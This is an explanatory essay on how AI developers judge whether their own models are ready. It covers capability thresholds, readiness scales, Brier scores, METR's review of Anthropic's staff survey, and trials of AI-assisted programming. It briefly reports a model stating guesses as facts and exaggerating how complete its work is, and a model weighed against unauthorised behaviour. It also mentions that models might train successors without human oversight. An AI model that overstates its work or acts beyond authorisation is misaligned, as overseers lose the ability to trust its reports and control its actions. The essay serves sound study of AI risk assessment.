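# Getting calibrated judgements from AI developers about whether their own systems are ready

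## What developers are asked, and what makes an answer calibrated

Before a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system or uses it internally, someone has to say whether it is ready. A readiness judgement is a statement by a person or company that a system has or has not reached a stated ability, or that it is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its judgements in two kinds of document. A system card is released with each new model and describes the model's tests and safety findings. A risk report is published at intervals and sets out the company's case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose.

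Large decisions follow from these statements. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its newest model after internal tests. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models after its stock market debut that November, so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In both cases the company was judging its own product. Long before AI companies did, forecasters, safety engineers and intelligence analysts faced a similar problem of getting accurate opinions from experts who may have a stake in the answer.

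### Four questions inside "is it ready?"

"Ready" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one question need not carry over to the others.

A developer may be asked whether its model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or further review. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed this threshold, citing among other things its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

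A different question is whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having that ability, so it has to judge its protections, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, access controls, payments to people who report flaws, and security against theft of the model. It judges the remaining risk low but not negligible.

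OpenAI's Astra model shows that these two questions can have very different answers. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's policy (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said that Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity, but that it would soon release the model broadly anyway, at first limiting the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI had moved closer to release even though its assessment of the model's capabilities had become more alarming. These decisions are consistent only if OpenAI had also judged that restricting access would contain the danger.

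Developers may also be asked whether a system is reliable enough for a particular use. A hospital might reject a note-taking system that poses no danger to the world because it gets too many notes wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra, the frontier model that OpenAI held back in September 2026, fell short of safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reliability also depends on the set-up around a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone but Mythos 5.1 directly only to vetted users.

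Finally, a manager may want to know whether the model can take over work from people. Anthropic asks whether its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It answered no for Mythos 5.1, mainly because its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to doing so. Anthropic also treats this question as a capability threshold, because a company that could automate its own research might speed up AI development dangerously. It says the model's main shortcomings as a researcher include reliability problems, such as stating guesses as facts and exaggerating how complete its work is.

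The wording of an answer matters as much as the question. Neither "We cannot rule it out" nor "We treat the model as having crossed" a threshold gives a probability. The first describes the state of the evidence, and the second may be a precaution adopted by people who privately think the model probably falls short.

### An earlier attempt at a standard answer

Engineers have tried to standardise such answers for half a century. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 1974, and NASA formally defined its seven steps in 1989. NASA extended the scale to nine steps in the 1990s, and industry and other government bodies adopted it. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* illustrates the two ends of the scale with fuel cells. If someone learns that hydrogen and oxygen can combine to generate electricity and suggests building a machine to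 do it, the technology is at TRL 1. The space shuttle's working fuel cells were at TRL 9.

Between those ends, an assessor asks what engineers have demonstrated and under what conditions. A laboratory demonstration is around level 4, and a system that works in a "relevant environment" is at level 6. Products that start development at higher levels seem to have less cost growth. The *TRA Guide* of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American federal programmes, compares four products. The Comanche helicopter began development with key technologies at levels 3 and 5, and its costs grew by 101 per cent. An anti-armour munition that began at levels 2 and 3 overran by 88 per cent. A satellite and a car whose technologies started at levels 6 and 8 had no cost growth. Four case studies cannot establish a rule, and GAO says that immature technology was only one of the Comanche's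 problems.

Even so, using the scale takes judgement. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its engineering handbook, has a section headed "Judgment Calls". Assessors must agree on what counts as a relevant environment, which varies by application, and on whether a piece of hardware is close enough to a prototype to count as one. A system takes the level of its lowest-rated component, or a lower level if nobody has yet put the components together. Senior engineers judge together how much lower. A proven technology moved into a new design or environment falls back to level 5, at least at first. AI developers often face this last problem, because a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently when it has tools and hours to work unattended.

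Ratings also go out of date. Experts consulted by GAO said a readiness rating stays useful for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology evolves.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes judging AI-enabled systems under military command on five criteria instead of a single number. The criteria are goals that match the commander's intent, justified confidence from testing, governance and oversight, sound data, and prepared human operators. This makes it harder to hide a weakness in an average. But someone still has to decide what score is satisfactory, and the framework allows a system to be used with one criterion only partly met if the need is urgent.

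A readiness level also differs from a danger threshold in which answer the developer prefers. A contractor wants to report that its technology is mature. An AI company facing a danger threshold usually has an easier time if it can report that its model is below it. The same company may therefore have reason to overstate a model's ability to customers and understate it to safety reviewers.

### Why tests do not settle the matter

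Developers are asked for their opinions because no test can answer these questions. One obstacle is saturation, which occurs when models score at or near the top of a test, so that it no longer separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them.

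A deeper difficulty is that the thresholds describe open-ended or future abilities. No test includes replacing the whole research staff as a task. According to the evaluation group METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic asked its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The answer depended on improvements that nobody had yet made.

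Developers still have to use judgement when they have a usable test. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether models can find the causes of real faults that its engineers have already solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent, but that threshold is itself a judgement. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful in practice, and the company suggested that the test result might be an artefact. It may well be right, but a company could also explain away a high score in this way.

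The people best placed to judge whether an AI system is ready usually work for its developer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own work and had no plans to release, so outsiders had no ordinary way to judge it. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* relays that account along with the companies' replies. Sources who choose to speak to a reporter are not a representative sample of the workforce, so the story cannot show how common the view is, but it does suggest that a developer's staff may not all agree with each other or with what their company announces.

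Experts can also disagree about the same model. Anthropic asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third chemist rated it 0.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Telling good judges from bad ones requires answers given as probabilities and later events that show who was right.

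A person is calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. If they say "80 per cent" about many claims, about 80 per cent of those claims should come true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

A forecaster can have calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose that a model is about to take ten tests and will pass three. Anna knows that models of this kind pass about 30 per cent of such tests, so she says 30 per cent for each. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she gives every test the same probability. Ben says 60 per cent for the three tests that the model will pass and 50 per cent for the other seven. He discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because the model passes all of the tests he rated at 60 per cent and none of those he rated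 at 50 per cent.

The Brier score puts a number on such forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

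Anna and Ben have almost the same average score over the ten tests (0.21 and about 0.22), although they know very different things. Statisticians can split the score into parts that show the difference. With a long enough record of Ben's forecasts, a listener could learn to read his 60 as "yes" and his 50 as "no", but nothing in Anna's answers would reveal which tests the model will pass. Which forecaster is more useful depends on the decision. A safety team choosing where to look for trouble needs Ben, while a board deciding whether to accept a risk needs calibrated forecasts, because it has to know whether "2 per cent" from its advisers really means 2 per cent or something nearer 20.

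Most published readiness judgements cannot be scored this way. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and only the catastrophe itself would show how wrong either word was. Questions that resolve sooner are easier to score. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan proposes giving a developer the results of some tests on its model and asking it to predict, yes or no, how the model will do on further tests, which the developer may not run first. A developer that did little better than chance would show that it understands its model poorly. If the developer gave probabilities instead, the examiner could also measure calibration. Chan also points out that underestimating a model's abilities may do more harm than overestimating them, whereas the Brier score penalises equal errors in either direction by the same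 amount.

### Three ways an answer goes wrong

Suppose a staff member says there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, when a fair reading of all the evidence would support 30 per cent. This could have happened in three different ways.

She may not know, perhaps because she has used the model only for short coding tasks and has never seen it run for a day with good tools. More evidence or more time with the model would help her.

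A developer may be deceiving herself. GAO calls optimism pervasive in government acquisition programmes, and describes managers who do not look closely at whether a technology is mature because they trust that lessons from earlier projects will be enough. Such a person reports what she believes, but she formed that belief poorly. More evidence may not help much if she interprets all of it the same way, and a promise of anonymity will not change an answer that she already thinks is true.

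Or she may be misreporting on purpose. She thinks the chance is 30 per cent but writes down 5, because a higher figure would delay a launch or annoy her manager. She already has the accurate number in mind, so what matters is whether she has a reason to share it.

The three faults look alike from outside. GAO observes that contractors' managers may be overly optimistic about their technology, especially before a contract award. That timing is consistent with either sincere enthusiasm or salesmanship. A poor Brier score doesn't distinguish the faults either, because it measures only how far the forecasts were from the outcomes. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one fault can leave the others uncorrected. Paying people for accuracy, for example, gives a liar a reason to stop lying, but it helps an ignorant person only if it prompts her to find out more.

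### Drawing answers from people and performance from models

In the study of expert opinion, "elicitation" means drawing a judgement out of a person by a planned method, such as a set sequence of questions, but in AI testing it means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists ways to do the second: prompting a model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. The paper cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training would.

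Testers try to find the upper limit of what a model can do, because a skilled attacker may find it too, whereas an interviewer tries to learn what a person actually believes. The interviewer has failed if the questions push the answer up or down.

When a developer asks its staff about a threshold, they have to estimate what the model could do with better elicitation than anyone has yet tried. Their own daily use may be a weak guide to that. METR doubts that staff are calibrated when surveys ask how AI affects their work, and is especially sceptical of their estimates of the most a model could do if they have not used it much.

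## How staff surveys and company reports judge readiness now

METR raised those doubts while reviewing Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). It reasoned that a model unable to do an entry-level researcher's job could not automate AI research, and that AI research, the field Anthropic knows best, would give early warning of a model's abilities in other sciences. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model can work on its own were saturated, so the case depended mainly on the opinions of the sixteen employees surveyed.

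### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The sixteen respondents had to say whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher, or "L4", within three months. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other responses.

Anthropic then messaged the five directly. It concluded that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

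One of the five had not directly answered the question about Opus 4.6, even after the follow-up, although Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Anthropic could accurately have reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

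Anthropic had also left the word "modest" out of its report. The staff had considered only modest improvements to the surrounding software, so a reader could have thought they had ruled out more than they did.

Anthropic had run a similar survey for Claude Opus 4.5. It treated that model as below the threshold if most of the surveyed staff thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most put their own speed-up from using it at less than threefold. The first-round answers about whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior would have passed a majority rule without any follow-up, since eleven of sixteen is a majority. But a majority is a weak standard for ruling out a danger, because if a quarter of the people who work with a model every day think it could do a junior colleague's job, there is a substantial chance that it can.

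### What METR found wrong with the survey

The most serious fault was that the survey had only one answer for every probability below 50 per cent. An employee who gave the model a 1 per cent chance of replacing a junior researcher and one who gave it 49 per cent would both have had to choose "under 50 per cent". Sixteen such answers could come from staff who think replacement is almost impossible or from staff who think it is nearly as likely as not. Surveying a thousand people with the same options would not help.

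The same box covers forecasts with very different Brier scores. If the model fails to replace anyone within three months, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001, which is almost perfect, while a forecast of 49 per cent scores 0.24, about the same as a forecast of 50 per cent. So Anthropic could not have told afterwards which of its staff had judged the model well. It also could not tell beforehand whether it faced a risk that most companies would accept or one that few would.

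METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) is a tier in Anthropic's safety policy with stricter requirements than the levels below it. In a bold opening statement, Anthropic told staff it would use the survey as a main input in ruling that level out or in. The crucial question appeared in a table about the capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had no objection to Anthropic explaining the survey's purpose, but it thought the title and opening could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule the level out. The table's heading could also lead them to understate what the model could do, because it showed what the company expected.

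The follow-up messages went only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

Checking only the alarming answers can bias a count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of sixteen people really think the model will succeed and twelve do not, but two people in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The count is still four, because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then questions only the four who gave the alarming answer, it finds the two who misread the question and moves them to "unlikely", but it never finds the two who made the opposite mistake. Correcting those two real errors lowers the count from four, which was right,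 to two.

METR also considered sixteen responses a small sample. Anthropic probably had less independent information than that number suggests, because colleagues at one company use the same tools and hear the same opinions.

METR graded each fault by how much it weakened the argument. It rated the leading wording and the selective follow-up, the faults that look most like bias, as minor, along with the small sample. It rated the coarse answer options as significant, along with its doubts about staff calibration, which came from its 2025 trial of developer productivity.

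All these faults reduce how much a reader should learn from the result. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can put a number on this. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold. If it is under the threshold, staff will agree that it is "unlikely" 95 per cent of the time. If it is over, a good survey would still produce that agreement only 5 per cent of the time. After a unanimous result, the reader's probability should be:

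(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6 per cent

Now suppose that the title, the answer options and the follow-up messages together would produce agreement half the time even if the model were over the threshold:

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5 per cent

The staff have given the same sixteen answers, but the remaining risk is about nine times as high. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Anthropic's survey. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

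### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the risk report alone. But METR had also done its own tests of the model, and by the time of the review the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model, scores on a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but still wanted the outside evidence.

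Anthropic did not have those months of public experience when it decided to release the model. Its conclusion seems to have been right, but one correct conclusion cannot show that its method is reliable, especially if most models at the time were below the threshold anyway.

METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage. It asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a description of what access each person had to the model and for how long. It also suggested tracking other signs of progress, such as how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power and how much the company spends on the inputs to AI research.

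Letting respondents enter any percentage would take little effort and would make it possible to score some of the answers. Answers about the next three months could be checked once those months had passed, although someone would still have to decide whether an improvement to the software was "modest".

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

METR also thought Anthropic had asked about too narrow a danger. A model might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This would not be full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously.

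Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the older policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Version 3.0, from February 2026, mentioned AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic defined this more clearly in April, after readers pointed out that the wording could be clarified.

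A model or a company can now meet the threshold in two ways. One is the full replacement of Anthropic's research staff, the test that Mythos 5.1 did not meet. The other, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, requires Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

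Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling each researcher's output. If engineers write code twice as fast but their experiments take as long as before, the models may improve only a little faster.

The result depends on what counts as a normal pace of progress. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose a company's expected rate is 10 points a year on some index, and its fastest sustained rate was 12. If its models now gain 21 points a year, progress is 2.1 times the expected rate but only 1.75 times the fastest. The new test relies more on measurement than a survey of sixteen colleagues does, but the company's own staff still have to judge what the baseline is, how much of the gain came from AI, and what to expect in future.

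Anthropic did begin to publish numbers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites estimates of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model. Readers can see from these figures how near the company thinks it is to the threshold, which they could not see from "under 50 per cent".

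Its formal position changed more than once during 2026:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Risk report | Opus 4.6 is not close to automating AI research | METR |
| August | Risk report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of two | Zinner |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | Progress has sped up by at least 1.5 times | thezvi |
| 2 November | First amendment to share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold | Zinner |
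| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain | Zinner |
| 10 November | Second amendment to share prospectus | The company has met the threshold, judging by what it expects from future models | Zinner |

### The August 2026 risk report

The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In it, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2" and that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR to look into this claim.

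Anthropic gave METR both the public and private versions of the report. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" is true of that figure but would be equally true of 1.1, so it didn't tell readers how close the speed-up was to 2. Anthropic's survey had likewise let staff answer "under 50 per cent" without saying how close to 50 they were. According to the American news site KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

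Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said it was plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

A speed-up of 1.97 is too close to the threshold of 2 to show whether it was crossed, because the uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than the difference. Anthropic also had to judge the cause. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, but it believed that its models were a key reason why the faster pace had continued. A company would report that it was below the threshold if it gave more weight to the first belief, but might report that it was above it if it gave more weight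 to the second.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not address the charge of understatement. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thought METR's accompanying study of the speed-up was "missing too much".

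By the time METR published on 5 November, almost four months after the date the risk report covered, the argument was about old models. In the meantime Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, one in August and September and the other in September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both sides could have agreed about July and still not known whether the company was over the threshold in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that progress was by then about twice as fast as before.

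Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in that assessment, went further the next day. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted report.

### A threshold met by forecast

Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

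Zinner's newsletter lists a bot as co-author, so its quotations from the filings may be inaccurate. But Playtech's Romanian article *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which draws on Gizmodo, describes the same change between the 2 and 10 November filings.

The day before the declaration, Anthropic had published a system card in which it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading. But each alone gives a very different impression of Anthropic's position.

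Anthropic has a good reason to take expectations into account. Test scores rise only after researchers have improved the models, so a company that waits for higher scores will act too late. This has apparently already happened. In its original prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that it had failed to notice one in the past.

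But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a claim about past test scores. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Because Anthropic gave only "met", outsiders cannot judge how good its forecast was. They eventually could have if it had given a probability that progress would reach a stated pace by a stated date.

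Anthropic had not yet published the promised explanation when it made its decision. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's post of 5 November, which said Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. On 12 November, Zinner checked Anthropic's newsroom and policy page for a separate announcement of the decision and found none. Anthropic said in the amendment that it was still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold implied.

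Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical activity in its AI development and to use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Declaring that it has met the threshold therefore changes what the company plans to monitor and protect, but does not by itself stop it from training the next model.

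Anthropic's staff have since also described progress by how much of the work of building a new model Claude leads. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said in December that this share was about zero per cent at the start of the year, 3 per cent by March and 26 per cent by August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). He thought that models might be able to train their successors without human oversight as early as 2027 if nobody intervened. The percentages depend on someone's judgement of what counts as "leading" a piece of work, even though they look more exact than a survey answer. When Anthropic published the August figure, it noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

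### OpenAI's milestone and what "cannot rule out" means

In September 2026, OpenAI also announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and that the company says it is making strong progress towards it.

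A system could qualify as OpenAI's "intern" and still fall well short of Anthropic's entry-level researcher, so the word could mislead readers who compare the two companies. Anthropic asked its staff whether a model could take over an entire entry-level job, while OpenAI's intern only has to do tasks that someone else has already defined. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

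OpenAI wanted to announce this milestone. Its earlier statement about Astra took a different form and concerned a threshold no developer would be pleased to reach. In that statement, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" a critical level of cyber ability.

To rule something out, a company must regard some probability, c, as low enough to ignore. "We cannot rule it out" then means only that the company puts the probability above c. If c is 1 per cent, the company may believe the chance is 2 per cent or 95 per cent. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's phrase what c is or how far above it the company's estimate lies.

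What the phrase means also depends on how much the company has tested. A developer that has run no tests can truthfully say that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and so can one that has run hundreds of tests and found worrying results in most of them. More evidence might lead the first developer to withdraw the statement and the second to replace it with a plain "yes", as OpenAI did when it later announced that Astra had reached the critical level. That announcement did not show that the earlier statement had been well calibrated, because "cannot rule out" would have been equally correct if Astra had turned out to be harmless.

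Still, the phrase can be a sensible basis for action. A safety team may have good reason to slow a release before it knows how likely the danger is, and OpenAI did slow the release of Astra. But the phrase can mislead readers who treat it as an estimate or compare it with another company's words. Suppose that staff at two companies each believe there is a 10 per cent chance that their model has a dangerous ability. Staff at one company tick "unlikely (<50% chance)" on a survey like Anthropic's, which helps to rule the danger out, while the other company announces that it cannot rule the danger out.

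## How staff estimates compare with measurements

Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4.5 depended partly on its staff's self-reported uplift, meaning their own estimates of how much more they produce with AI than without it. These estimates are easier to check than most readiness judgements, such as whether a model could replace a junior researcher, because programming tasks can be timed.

Workers who estimate how much time AI saves them have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. A programmer who fixes a bug in an hour with AI never learns how long it would have taken her otherwise, because she fixes it only once.

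### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that four METR researchers ran with sixteen programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as faults to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each job took, including any changes that a colleague asked for on review. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

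Chance decided where AI was allowed, so hard jobs were equally likely to fall in either group. A difference in average time between the groups therefore reflects the effect of allowing AI, apart from luck, and the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for any remaining difference in difficulty. They also had each job defined before the coin flip. This helps avoid a problem with counting lines of code or completed tasks, which can make developers seem more productive than they are, since AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or a developer may split one job into three.

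| Estimate | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, these developers thought they needed about 80 minutes with it, but they actually needed about 119.

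This gap is hard to explain except as misjudgement. The estimate and the measurement cover the same people, tasks and quantity, so a vague question or an unusual group of workers cannot explain the difference. The developers had no launch or AI product sales at stake, so they probably believed their estimates.

After weeks of work, the developers had lowered their estimate of the time AI saved them only from 24 per cent to 20, although it had slowed them by 19 per cent. Each had completed about fifteen jobs of very different sizes, so the slowdown would have been hard to notice without statistical analysis. More time with a tool improves a person's judgement only if they can see when they were wrong, and in ordinary work they rarely can.

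The slowdown is less certain than the gap. With sixteen participants, the confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2 to 39 per cent. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out that the participants knew when they were using AI, because there is no placebo for a coding assistant. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that later models might well speed up the same developers. The tools they tested are now far out of date, so the 19 per cent figure is weak evidence about present models.

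### Why the follow-up trial could not give a clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and collected data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, on more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

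METR thought these figures were probably too low. By then many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

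A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the jobs it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI would cut three of them to 15 minutes each but make no difference to the other seven. It would reduce the total from 600 minutes to 465, a saving of 22.5 per cent. If the developer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

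METR wanted to test the developers' beliefs about AI, but those beliefs now influenced which tasks it could include. It could not correct for this by assuming that the missing tasks had gone as well as the developers expected, because the first trial had shown that such expectations were unreliable.

Other problems made the results less reliable. Some people started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they could not say how long the first had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of documentation or tests, depended on whether they could use AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown, although conversations with participants led it to think that AI was helping more than in early 2025.

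The obvious fixes to METR's experiment would create other problems. METR could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from holding back tasks they don't want to risk doing without AI, but even more people might then refuse to join. It could set fixed tasks, but these would be less like real work. Experiments also become more expensive as AI improves, because researchers must pay people for the hours they work without it.

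### What 349 technical workers said

Surveys are much cheaper than measurements, and METR ran one between February and April 2026 to find out whether better questions would improve the answers. It published the responses of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians from three differently worded questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

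METR had expected the estimates of speed to be higher, because AI changes which tasks people choose. In its example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Adding her 36 hours of usual work, she has done 156 hours of work in 40, a speed-up of 3.9 times. But without AI she would never have spent three weeks on a website, and having one may add very little to her research.

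"How much faster are you?" can refer to the work a person would have done without AI, or to the work they now do because AI has made it quick. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff have had the second meaning in mind when answering surveys, which would raise their answers even if every time estimate were correct.

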